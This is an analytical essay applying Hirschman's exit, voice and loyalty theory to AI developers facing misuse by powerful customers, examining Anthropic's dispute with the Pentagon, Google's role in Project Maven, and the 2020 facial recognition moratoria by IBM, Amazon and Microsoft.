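# Exit versus voice for AI developers facing misuse by powerful customers

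## Exit, voice and the position of an AI supplier

An AI developer that sells to an army, an intelligence service or a police force may believe that the customer is misusing its system, or is about to. Misuse here means a use that the developer considers seriously harmful or outside its terms, even if the use is lawful and the customer disagrees. The developer can stay and argue for limits, or stop supplying the customer. Social scientists call the first course voice and the second exit, following the economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*.

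A recent example is the dispute between Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the current administration calls the Department of War). In July 2025 Anthropic signed a deal with the department worth up to $200 million, which both sides were keen on, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic and the Pentagon Need Real Alignment on AI* (2026). The Pentagon then sought to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", meaning that the law, rather than the vendor's policy, would limit use. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, which Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) lists as mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Neither side gave way, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a finding that restricts a supplier in defence contracts on security grounds. Anthropic sued. In August 2026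 a federal judge in California found one such designation to be "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026). A month later an appeals court upheld the blacklisting under a different statute, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

Anthropic wanted to keep supplying the customer, with two exceptions, but the customer ended the arrangement. Hirschman's theory fits parts of this case well and others badly.

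### Hirschman's theory

Hirschman considered how people respond when a firm, school or government they depend on gets worse at what it does. They can exit, as when a customer buys elsewhere, an employee quits or a citizen emigrates. Or they can use voice, which covers any attempt to change conduct from within the relationship, in Hirschman's words "all the way from faint grumbling to violent protest". Exit is the economist's remedy, and it is quiet and impersonal. Nobody who switches brands has to explain why. Voice is a political process that takes time, can turn into a confrontation and depends on other people to succeed. But it includes reasons, so a manager who reads complaints can learn what is wrong instead of only seeing from falling sales that something is.

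Hirschman used the example of a publicly funded school whose teaching gets worse to show how losing customers can fail to make an organization reform. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose one parent would pay $6,000 a year to undo the decline, another would pay $1,000, and a good private school charges $5,000. The first parent moves the child and the second stays. The school has then lost the parent who could have identified exactly what had failed and would have complained the most. Because its public funding continues, the school faces little financial pressure to improve. A price rise would not separate parents in this way, because it takes the same sum from everybody. A fall in quality hurts most those who care most about it, and they leave first if they can afford to.

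Hirschman concluded from this that a tight monopoly could be better than competition in such cases, because parents with high standards who could not leave would have to stay and press for improvements.

Preventing exit is not a good way to strengthen voice, because the possibility of exit affects voice in two opposite ways. People who can leave easily have less reason to complain, and when leaving takes no effort, the best critics go before anyone hears from them. But the other side has more reason to listen to people who could leave, since those who can't have nothing to threaten. Voice tends to be strongest between these extremes, when members could leave but would rather stay.

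Some scholars reject the middle position. They conclude from formal models of the exit-voice game that power comes only from being able to leave easily, so the way to help weak members is to give them more alternatives. Schoppa, in *Taking Voice Seriously*, replies that this view overlooks that people organise when they cannot easily leave. They may build a collective voice that none of them would have bothered with if each could easily have left on their own.

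Exit does not always weaken voice. In East Germany in 1989, growing emigration drove people who wanted to stay to protest for change, and Hirschman acknowledged in a 1993 article that exit and voice had worked together there. Critics have also said that Hirschman's book pays too little attention to the free-rider problem. Voice takes effort and everyone benefits if it works, so each person would prefer that someone else speak up.

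Loyalty is the attachment that keeps someone in a relationship they could leave, which gives voice time to work. Hirschman's loyal member stays expecting to be heard, or at least hoping to help put things right, rather than out of blind obedience. Loyalty matters most when exit is easy, because little else then keeps the people who care about quality from leaving. Later writers emphasized the drawback that a loyal member may just keep quiet.

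The last part of the theory concerns goods whose effects people cannot escape by leaving. Someone who stops buying a bad brand of car is rid of the bad car, but a parent who gives up on the public school still lives in a town full of people whom that school educated. A public good, such as police protection, reaches everyone whether or not they pay for it, and a public evil is its harmful counterpart. A member who stops contributing to a public evil still has to live with it, so the usual comparison between life inside the organisation and life outside it is not enough. Anyone who cares about the result also has to ask whether the organisation will behave worse once they have gone, because if it will, leaving may hurt even the person who leaves.

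### When the one who leaves is the seller

Military and police uses of AI closely resemble Hirschman's public evils, at least to a developer that objects to them. Engineers whose company stops supplying a mass surveillance programme remain under surveillance if the programme continues. Exit does reliably end the company's own part in it. Tufts University's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* lists ending one's complicity in a group's actions among the plain reasons for leaving it. Avoiding complicity and changing the customer's conduct are separate goals, though arguments about AI suppliers often conflate them. A developer needs to know what the customer did next only if it wants to change that conduct.

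The seller's position also differs from that of Hirschman's customer in who loses money. When customers leave a failing firm, the firm loses revenue and its managers feel the loss. When a supplier leaves, the supplier loses the revenue and the customer keeps its budget. The customer does lose a tool, but how much that hurts depends on who else sells one.

An AI supplier's complaint also differs from the kind in Hirschman's 1970 theory, where a firm has declined unintentionally and its managers would presumably like to recover once they understand the problem. Much of the value of voice in that theory comes from the information it supplies. But a state agency that does what a developer calls misuse generally intends to do it. The Pentagon, for example, understood Anthropic's objection and disagreed with it. Supplying information does little in such a dispute, so the supplier has to bargain,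 which requires leverage.

The school problem also applies to AI suppliers, with the careful supplier in place of the demanding parent. In February 2026 the Pentagon was pushing four leading AI labs to allow their models to be used for "all lawful purposes", including weapons development and intelligence collection, and Anthropic had not agreed, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). If the lab with the most objections leaves, the remaining labs, which object less on average, will settle any further limits with the customer. This is only a tendency, since the replacement may hold similar limits, or the departure may strengthen the others' resolve, as emigration did for those who stayed in East Germany.

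The largest difference is power. Shoppers who leave a shop don't expect it to retaliate, but a powerful customer can retaliate against a supplier. Such a customer can find other suppliers, punish a refusal or change the rules the supplier works under. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026) noted that the US government had previously applied the supply-chain risk designation only to foreign companies. The government also threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, which could have forced Anthropic to drop contract provisions the Pentagon had already accepted, or perhaps to remove safeguards from its models. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since one treats the product as too risky to buy and the other as too important to do without. The designation also affects more than the lost contract. The version an appeals court upheld in September, by two votes to one,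 restricts both the military's use of Claude and defence contractors' use of it on Pentagon work, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

Government lawyers argued in May 2026 that the military and its vendors could not workably rely on a company that might "pull the plug" at any time over its "ideological" views, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The concern is reasonable, since an officer who builds a plan around a piece of software needs it to keep working. This makes it awkward to apply Hirschman directly. The possibility of exit gives the supplier's voice its force, but this buyer sees it as a defect in the product, so reminding the buyer that the supplier could leave also gives it a reason to replace the supplier first.

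The worry about reliability reflects an argument about who should decide. Elected governments answer to voters and courts, and vendors do not. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, a 2025 article on defence contracting, points out that the Pentagon is always bound by the laws of war and must check that an AI application meets legal and ethical policy before it is used. The companies that build and sell these applications do not have those duties. Policymakers also say that the security stakes justify pressure on suppliers, and Loyola University Chicago's *The Government's Block of Anthropic and the Future of AI Procurement* compares this to Washington's long-standing treatment of semiconductors and telecommunications equipment. A developer can answer that the law was written before anyone could buy these systems,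 and that a seller is ordinarily free to turn down business. Both answers have some force, but neither explains why a company's judgement should prevail over a legislature's once the legislature has considered the use in question.

### The range of responses

Between saying nothing and walking away lies a good deal of room. In rough order of severity, a supplier can choose among these:

1. Private objection. Executives or engineers tell the customer what worries them, and nobody outside hears about it. This costs almost nothing, which is also why the customer can ignore it.
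2. Use terms. The supplier writes limits into the contract or its usage policy. The firmest kind is a red line, a use that the developer says it will not support on any terms.
3. Monitoring. The supplier checks whether the customer keeps to the terms, by reading logs, demanding audits or building in technical blocks. A customer that runs the model on its own closed network may leave the supplier very little to check.
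4. Refusing renewal. The supplier serves out the contract and declines to sign another. It breaks no promise, and the customer has time to look elsewhere.
5. Partial exit. The supplier withdraws one service, unit or use and keeps the rest of the relationship.
6. Full exit. The supplier ends the whole relationship.
7. Public denunciation. The supplier tells the world what the customer did and why it left, and perhaps campaigns against the practice.

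A company can combine these steps rather than take them one at a time. Without monitoring, terms of use amount to a request. Even signed terms are not secure when the other party is a state, as the threat to use the Defense Production Act showed.

Partial exit is the most interesting of the seven because it combines exit and voice. The supplier shows that it is willing to give something up, while keeping a channel open to argue about the rest. It also keeps most of the revenue, so sceptics may call partial exit a token gesture. They will be right if the customer could simply move the disputed work to another product, from the same supplier or a rival.

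Denunciation comes last because it is the hardest step to take back. But as Hirschman noted, when a supplier leaves silently, others do not learn why. A supplier that hopes to influence other sellers or a legislature will therefore usually have to speak. Publicity can also make the customer less willing to negotiate. After Anthropic went to court in March 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, saw little chance of resuming negotiations, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Official Sees Little Chance to Revive Anthropic AI Deal* (2026).

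### Who faces the choice

So far "the supplier" has meant the company, which has the most direct leverage over the customer because it holds the contract and can switch the service off. But the company also has to satisfy investors, who can exit too. *The Cost of Conscience*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that 1789 Capital, a venture firm whose partners include Donald Trump Jr., declined to join Anthropic's $30 billion funding round in early 2026 and cited the company's advocacy.

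Employees face the same choice between exit and voice, but their voice reaches the customer only if it first moves their employer. They can sign letters, refuse assignments or resign, and a resignation hurts the firm more because their skills are scarce. During the Anthropic dispute, one letter of support among staff at competing companies gathered some 850 signatures, and some employees reportedly threatened to leave, according to The Atlantic's *Anthropic’s Ethical Stand Could Be Paying Off*. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) argues that AI workers have changed their workplaces before and could do so again, though it also cites some evidence that big AI companies now take on more military work with less resistance from staff. Hirschman's theory needs adjusting for employees because managers have authority over them that shops don't have over customers,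 and a manager may mistake a complaint for disloyalty. Loyal employees, who should speak up according to the theory, may therefore say nothing.

It is hard to say how much such pressure affects companies' decisions. The 2025 article on defence contracting finds that at least some commercial AI firms cite the ethical concerns of employees or financial backers as a reason not to compete for Pentagon work, but it notes that research beyond anecdotal case studies is limited. A firm may also cite its employees' ethical concerns when its real reason for avoiding a contract is that the process is slow and the work unprofitable.

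The third group is the customer's own officials, including the officers, analysts and lawyers who see how the system is used. They know more than any vendor and are closest to the decision, but they work under secrecy rules and their superiors can usually replace them. Hirschman wrote about such officials, the doubters who stayed in the US government during the Vietnam War. When an official objects internally, a company's refusal may help by giving the official something to cite, or it may hurt by removing the vendor's engineers who would have been allies.

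### What to look for in each case

Four facts do most to decide whether a given exit or protest could have worked.

One factor is the influence the supplier had at the time, which is better judged by what the customer would immediately have been unable to do without it than by market value. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights noted that when the Pentagon was considering the break, Claude was the only large language model it could use in classified settings. Anthropic therefore had far more bargaining power than a $200 million contract would suggest. Such influence can fade quickly, because a customer that feels dependent starts looking for alternatives.

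The effect of a supplier's exit also depends on who could replace it, how soon, and with what restrictions. The customer ends up better placed than before if a rival takes over in a week with no restrictions, but not if the rival needs two years or insists on similar terms.

Leaving a customer may be only a gesture if it costs the company little, but if it costs a great deal, the company may not be able to do it again. The total cost depends on more than the lost contract, since retaliation can hurt the company's other business and public approval can bring in new business. The Atlantic quoted an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that Claude had broken its sign-up record every day for about a week during the dispute.

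What the customer did afterwards is the hardest thing to establish, and the one that accounts of a dramatic departure most often skip. When a contract ends, the customer may have stopped the disputed use, narrowed it, carried on with another supplier's product, or never have planned it in the first place. It may also still want the product. Axios reported that in May 2026, while the Trump administration's lawyers were defending the designation of Anthropic in court, the administration was trying to work out how to use Mythos, the company's most powerful model yet, against cyber threats.

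## Google and Project Maven

American drones in Iraq and Afghanistan recorded more video than trained analysts could watch, and some of it was never reviewed, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS. The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 to have software go through the video first. A model would mark vehicles, people and other objects of interest, and an analyst would check the marks.

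Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Katrina Manson's book on Maven, describes the project's modest beginnings. A colleague of Marine colonel Drew Cukor, the project's founder, paid a startup $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone video. In the demonstration, a white dot appeared whenever a particular object came into view. This impressed the deputy secretary of defense, who approved the project in April 2017. The team had software running in Somalia by the end of the year, but the special operators there found it useless and disconnected it. Even after improvements, more than half of its detections were wrong. But during one live raid, an algorithm detected someone hiding in the bushes whom all the human screeners had missed.

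Google won an 18-month contract to work on Maven in September 2017, and supplied software and expertise for analysing the footage. The contract was worth a few million dollars, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*, but leaked emails reported by The Verge (2018) showed that Google expected annual revenue from similar military AI projects to grow from $15 million to $250 million.

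### The protest of 2018

The public learned of Google's role in March 2018. In April more than 3,000 employees signed a letter objecting that the company "should not be in the business of war", a number that grew to nearly 4,000 by mid-May, according to Gizmodo's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract* (2018). The signatories asked Google to cancel the contract immediately and adopt a policy against future military work. Nearly a dozen staff resigned, according to Silicon Republic's *Google staff resign in protest of continuing military collaboration*. Google's description of the technology as non-offensive did not satisfy them.

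According to Common Dreams (2018), the head of Google Cloud, Diane Greene, told employees on 1 June that Google would not renew the contract. The protesters won less than they asked for. Google kept working on Maven until the contract ran out in March 2019, and it did not promise to turn down other military AI contracts, according to The Intercept (2018). In early 2019 a senior vice president, Kent Walker, repeated the pledge not to renew, but his email appeared to hedge on whether Google would cut all ties with the project, according to The Intercept (2019).

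Google also published a set of AI Principles in June 2018. They included a list of applications that it would not pursue, which Turner (2026), in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, quotes. Two of the exclusions matter here:

- weapons, or other technologies, whose main purpose or use is "to cause or directly facilitate injury to people";
- surveillance technology "violating internationally accepted norms".

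These exclusions were much narrower than the policy the employees had wanted, since they left Google free to sell cloud storage, translation or cybersecurity to the military. It isn't even obvious that they covered Maven. Software that finds a truck in a video does not injure anyone, but it can help somebody else do so, and Google would decide how direct that help had to be for the exclusions to apply. The principles did have some effect. In October 2018 Google dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, and Turner attributes the withdrawal to the principles.

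In *Activism by the AI Community*, Belfield (2020) attributes the employees' influence to a coherent shared culture and strong bargaining power, which they had because companies were competing for a limited supply of AI researchers. A company in that position has to take threats to quit seriously. It also helped that the contract was small, although Google hoped it would lead to substantial business.

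### Maven after Google

The Pentagon could easily find other suppliers. More than 100 companies had attended an industry event for Maven in October 2017, according to Fortune (2018). Microsoft and Amazon took over when Google left, according to Windows Central's *When Google abandoned a Pentagon project in 2018*, which draws on contracts that the researcher Jack Poulson found.

Google's own algorithms also stayed in use. Kraus writes that they supported operations in Afghanistan until the contract ended, and that the Maven team then kept using them while another company maintained them. Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped its Maven work, so Maven lost two suppliers in about ten months. The description fits Xnor.ai, a Seattle startup that Apple acquired that January for a reported $200 million. Xnor.ai had been working on Maven alongside another startup, Clarifai, according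 to AppleInsider's *Apple nixed Xnor.ai's involvement in Pentagon's Project Maven following acquisition*. Apple left without public protest, and Wingfield and Gold, in *Apple Ends AI Startup’s Work on ‘Project Maven’ After Acquisition*, note only that Apple had shown less interest in military contracts than its rivals.

Palantir, which makes software for combining and analysing data, gained the most. Google had helped to build models that detect objects, whereas Palantir built the platform on which soldiers see those detections together with maps, intelligence reports and the positions of their own forces. The usual account that Palantir took over the job Google gave up, as in The Next Web's *Palantir took over Project Maven* (2019), is therefore only roughly right. Cukor had begun working with Palantir and a university laboratory on such a platform in 2018, before Google's contract ended.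 Palantir's business with the Pentagon had seemed to be winding down, and a member of the Maven team told Manson that the project "brought Palantir back to life".

Palantir's prototype became the Maven Smart System. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing it for targeting in 2020 and, after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, used it to find possible targets for the Ukrainians. The corps passed on 70 possible targets on some days and 267 on its busiest day. In 2023 the Pentagon published a notice justifying its purchase of the system from Palantir without competition (Poulson, 2023, *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool*). Project Maven could choose among many suppliers in 2018, but by 2023 it depended on Palantir for its main platform.

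CSIS reports that in exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of one that had needed more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. It also reports that the system had over 20,000 users in May 2025, the month the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract passed $1 billion. In the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets, with Anthropic's Claude providing its language-model functions. In March 2026 the deputy secretary of defense ordered that Maven become a programme of record, which gives it a settled place in the Pentagon's budget. Every American regional command already used it by then, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

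The employees who signed the 2018 letter were right about how Maven would develop. A human still approves each target, but one officer described the approval to Manson as a rapid "Accept. Accept. Accept." General Chris Donahue, who commanded the 18th Airborne Corps during its early support for Ukraine, agreed that Maven was a weapons system.

### Google's return to military work

Google returned to Pentagon work in stages. In December 2022 it won a share of a $9 billion military cloud contract, which its principles allowed. On 4 February 2025 it removed the exclusions on weapons and surveillance that it had adopted six years and eight months earlier. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of the company's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, co-wrote the announcement, which cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership".

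In July 2025 Google signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, the same sum as Anthropic's. That December the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a staff service that runs on Google's Gemini models, and in March 2026 Google extended Gemini agents to the Pentagon's three million personnel on unclassified systems. In April it agreed to provide Gemini on classified networks too. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* (2026) describes the April deal as an amendment to the $200 million contract, but a Google spokesperson called it an extension of an agreement from November.

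Under the contract, the Pentagon may use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose". Employees worried most about two uses, mass surveillance inside the United States and autonomous weapons that lack "appropriate" human control. The contract states only that Google's models are not meant for either and "should not" serve them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI says in The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* that this wording is not legally binding, so the Pentagon would not breach the contract by ignoring it. Google has no right to veto lawful operational decisions and must help adjust its safety filters when the government asks. It could hardly enforce the terms, because it can't see what users do on a classified network that is cut off from the internet. The reported terms are more permissive than OpenAI's, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military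 AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

According to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, Google answered that it was proud to be one of many companies supporting national security, and gave logistics, cybersecurity, translation and fleet maintenance as examples. It still refuses some military projects. In February 2026 it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice controls for drone swarms, after it had already advanced. Google told the government that it lacked resources, but records reviewed by Bloomberg showed that the decision followed an internal ethics review. The company apparently distinguishes between building a weapon and selling a general-purpose model to people who may use it in one, but on a classified network it cannot check whether its model is used in a weapon.

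Around 600 employees, including more than 20 directors and vice presidents, signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to reject classified work because Google could not otherwise be sure of avoiding harmful uses. Google signed the deal at almost the same time, then told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the military. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the letter had about a thousand signatures by early May, a quarter of the 2018 total. The agreement stayed in place, and people continued to leave over the contracts, including a director whose departure was reported in June in *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) and an engineer interviewed in October in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026). *The end of an era at Google DeepMind*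 (Fortune, 2026) reports that insiders counted a "bruising internal fight over defense contracts" among Google DeepMind's troubles that summer.

Current and former employees gave Nolan several reasons for their weaker position. Layoffs have made staff easier to replace, and managers hope that AI will replace more of them. After the Maven protest, Google shut down its internal social network and many mailing lists, which had made it easy to organise. Many employees did not know about the deal, because Google never clearly told them it was negotiating one. Google could leave Maven in 2018 without fear of punishment, but in 2026 the Pentagon had just blacklisted Anthropic for refusing similar terms.

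### Did the withdrawal slow military AI?

People draw opposite lessons from this history. Some hold that employees used their voice to get Google to exit, and that this delayed and constrained military AI. Others hold that Google lost its influence by exiting, that Maven continued intact, and that the exit lasted less than seven years.

The Pentagon's alarm at the time supports the more favourable view. Internal documents and interviews showed a department "reeling" from the loss, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *The Pentagon tries to win hearts and minds in Silicon Valley*, and current and former officials feared "disastrous effects", according to Tadjdeh, in *Google Versus The Pentagon*. But these officials wanted technology companies to cooperate, which gave them reason to stress the damage, and their fears don't show that the damage occurred. In November 2019 Lieutenant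 General Jack Shanahan, who had led Maven, called Google's departure "a little bit of a canary in a coal mine", according to FedScoop's *Google’s departure from Project Maven*. He blamed the project's leaders for not being open about it from the start. He saw nothing controversial in the work itself and concluded that the Pentagon should explain it better.

A member of the Maven team has blamed Google's resistance for delaying the project. After an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, he wrote on LinkedIn that they would have lived if the effort to put AI on drone feeds "had not been delayed". Maven played no part in the strike. His is the most direct testimony of a delay, but he has a grievance, and nobody can check whether better software would have stopped the strike. His account also complicates the case for crediting the protest, because if he is right,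 people died because of the delay. A Google engineer who had opposed the contract told Manson that people always claim such systems will save lives without specifying how, though the claim about Kabul was at least specific. Kraus considers the net effect of automation on civilian deaths unclear, since faster targeting may also lead commanders to order more strikes.

There is better evidence that the protest constrained Google itself. The company stayed out of the JEDI competition and kept its written exclusions for nearly seven years. Its reputation for leaving outlasted them. In March 2026 the New York Times reported, in a passage Turner quotes, that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped the Maven contract and might back out again. The drone-swarm decision suggests that some internal restraint remained after Google removed the written exclusions.

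Belfield judged in 2020 that activism had "temporarily paused, and perhaps lastingly complicated" relations between the military and technology companies, above all Google. Google did pause, but the pause did not spread to the rest of the industry, and Microsoft and Amazon were willing to do the work. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, based on a survey and interviews of decision-makers at AI companies, found that the industry regards the Pentagon as an attractive customer despite its procurement rules. By May 2026 the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies, including Google, for AI on classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

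The critics are therefore right that the programme survived and that Google reversed itself. Their claim that Google lost influence is weaker, because there is little sign that it had any over Maven to lose. Neither Kraus nor CSIS describes it pressing for limits on the project while it was a supplier. Returning did not bring it much influence either. By April 2026 Google was supplying the Pentagon's whole workforce, yet it still accepted terms that experts consider unenforceable. The treatment of Anthropic and the readiness of OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI to sign would be enough to explain that concession, though Google may also have had to concede more because officials doubted that it would stay.

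Google had written its own principles and could have rewritten them at any time, whatever happened with Maven, so the timing of the reversal doesn't show that the exit was a mistake either. A stronger criticism is that the protest may have made the programme harder for the public to monitor. Not long after the controversy, the Pentagon exempted Maven from requests under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public ask for government records. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the protest led to the exemption.

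It is not known whether Maven itself slowed down. The growth of the Maven Smart System does not rule out a delay, because a programme delayed in 2019 could still be enormous by 2026. The system also grew for reasons that had little to do with Google, such as Palantir's platform and the war in Ukraine. Maven's early difficulties do not show that there was a delay either, since operators were rejecting the software while Google was still working on it. Maven also spread to more than 60 sites in 2018, the year of the protest.

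An answer would require the Pentagon's schedule for Maven from before June 2018, to compare with the dates when each capability reached users. It would also require the detection models' error rates before and after Google left in March 2019, and again after Apple withdrew its new subsidiary in January 2020. Records of the money and engineering time spent replacing the two companies would help separate the effect of their departures from ordinary technical trouble. It would also help to know whether any other company declined Maven work because of the protest, since such a refusal leaves no contract for a researcher to find. Most of this material is unavailable, because Maven's budget is also classified. Manson's hundreds of interviews are the best substitute so far, but many of the people who know what happened also helped build the system.

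## Facial recognition and the police after 2020

Google was alone in leaving Project Maven, and other suppliers carried on the work. In June 2020, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft all stopped or paused sales of facial recognition to US police within four days. They announced no joint plan, but this is the closest AI suppliers have come to a collective exit.

Facial recognition software turns a photograph of a face into a numerical template and measures how similar it is to other templates. A one-to-one comparison checks whether two photographs show the same person, as when a phone unlocks. Police trying to identify a suspect need a one-to-many search, which compares one face with a database and lists the closest matches. Someone has to choose the similarity score above which two faces count as a match. A lower threshold finds more true matches but more false ones too, and a false match can put an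 innocent person on a list of suspects.

### The commitments of June 2020

The announcements came during the protests that followed the killing of George Floyd by a Minneapolis police officer. IBM made the first on 8 June, when its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Congress that the company no longer offered "general purpose" facial recognition or analysis software (Meyer, 2020, *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance*). IBM would also stop developing and researching the technology (Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, 2020, *IBM will no longer develop facial recognition technology*). The commitment had no end date and was not limited to police. IBM would still support existing clients, but it would not market, sell or update the products (ASIS International, *IBM Discontinues Facial Recognition Business to Advance Racial Equality*).

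Amazon followed on 10 June with a two-paragraph statement, *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition*. Rekognition is an image-analysis service that customers rent over the internet. Organisations that use it to rescue trafficking victims and find missing children could continue. Amazon hoped that the year "might give Congress enough time to implement appropriate rules". In May 2021 it extended the moratorium until further notice (Reuters, *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software*).

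On 11 June Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that the company would not sell facial recognition technology to US police departments until there was a national law "grounded in human rights" (Vanian, 2020, *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police*). Microsoft had no US police departments as customers for the technology at the time (Los Angeles Times, 2020, *Microsoft says it won't sell facial recognition software to police*), so it was promising not to enter a market, which costs less than leaving one. Neither Amazon's statement nor Microsoft's mentioned federal agencies.

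### The evidence on error rates

Researchers had been publishing evidence of bias for more than two years. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested how accurately three commercial products classified gender in photographs of 1,270 members of parliament. No product misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but the error rates for darker-skinned women were 20.8% for Microsoft, 34.5% for the Chinese product Face++ and 34.7% for IBM.

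All three companies released new versions within seven months. Raji and Buolamwini tested these in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and found that errors on darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon's system, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31.37% of darker-skinned women.

Guessing someone's gender is a different task from finding them in a database, so these figures do not show how often a police search would go wrong. A 2018 test by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) was closer to a police search. Rekognition wrongly matched 28 members of Congress, disproportionately people of colour, with police mugshots, according to FedScoop's *Justice Department discloses FBI project with Amazon Rekognition tool*. Amazon answered that false positives don't make the technology flawed, and that users need to set a suitable threshold.

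The broadest evidence came in December 2019 from NIST, the US government's standards agency, which tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images. In one-to-one matching, false positives were often 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm. In one-to-many searches of 1.6 million FBI mugshots, African American women had the highest rates of false positives. But some algorithms did not show this disparity, and the most equitable were also among the most accurate. Amazon had not submitted its algorithms for testing.

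These findings are a better argument for a pause than for a permanent exit, because vendors can reduce error rates, and IBM and Microsoft already had. Civil liberties groups also objected that police could use the technology to track people who attend a protest, which a system that made no errors would do even better. In his letter, Krishna relied mainly on this second objection, citing mass surveillance and racial profiling, while Amazon gave no specific reason.

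The error rates do not explain the timing either. NIST's results were six months old, and the ACLU (2020) had led a campaign against Amazon's police sales for two years. IBM had reportedly been considering its decision for several months. The protests probably made the companies feel they had to act at once on an existing embarrassment.

### Who supplied the police instead

The three companies had never been the main suppliers, and the market already belonged largely to specialists. Amazon did not disclose how many police departments used Rekognition, and SiliconANGLE (2020) named only two, in Florida and Oregon. NEC of Japan and Idemia of France had long sold fingerprint and face matching to governments. Clearview AI, a New York startup, had built a searchable database by copying billions of photographs from social media and other websites. BuzzFeed News found in 2021 that employees of about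 1,800 public agencies had used or tried Clearview before February 2020, several months before the moratoria.

The best-known early wrongful arrest also involved specialist vendors. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for a theft he had not committed, after a DataWorks Plus system that included NEC algorithms falsely matched him. If all three companies had left the market a year earlier, the police would still have had that system.

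It is hard to say whether local police use of facial recognition rose or fell after June 2020. Clearview's chief executive told the BBC in 2023 that the company had run nearly a million searches for US police, but that figure comes from the seller and, without dates, does not show a trend.

Federal use is better documented and has grown. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) contracted with Clearview in September 2025, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*. ICE agents also photograph people's faces with a phone app called Mobile Fortify, which compares the photos with government records and returns possible matches with names and dates of birth. The Department of Homeland Security's inventory of AI uses listed NEC as the app's vendor, according to Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify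 powered by NEC*.

The Department of Homeland Security's face-scanning app draws on databases of more than 1.2 billion face images, and agents have used it while detaining suspected undocumented immigrants and American protesters, according to Bloomberg Government's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026). Under the department's last known policy, a match may not be the sole basis for law enforcement action. EPIC's *Coalition Letter on ICE Mobile Fortify* (2025), from civil liberties organisations, accuses ICE of treating a match as definitive proof of immigration status.

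Local police can now get facial recognition without buying it. In November 2025, Customs and Border Protection provided a facial recognition app for state and local officers, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. A vendor's promise not to sell to police departments does not cover an app that a federal agency gives them. The FBI's uses of AI, which include facial recognition, rose from 19 in 2024 to 50 in 2025, according to FedScoop.

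When Smith made Microsoft's pledge, he warned that if responsible companies "cede this market to those that are not prepared to take a stand", the result might not serve the country or its Black citizens, according to Prothom Alo's *Microsoft won’t sell facial recognition tech to police*. The sellers that replaced the companies that left differed from them in which customers and uses they would accept. They were not necessarily worse at recognising faces, since an NEC algorithm was among the most accurate in NIST's tests.

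The strongest case for the moratoria is that they may have stopped the market from growing faster. Amazon could have offered face searches to every small police department in the country at very low prices; the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, reportedly paid about $7 a month. Some departments that would have tried a service that cheap may never have signed a contract with a specialist. This effect is plausible, but nobody has measured it.

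### What the three companies did next

IBM returned to government face matching within weeks. In August 2020 it had a £7 million British contract to build an interface through which police could search national databases, including for biometric matches, according to Biometric Update's *Home Office signs £7M deal with IBM to build controversial biometric database*. A much larger contract followed in 2023. The Home Office (2023), Britain's interior ministry, published a £54.7 million agreement for a platform to match fingerprints and faces. The third of its five stages adds face matching for immigration, and the last is "facial matching for law enforcement".

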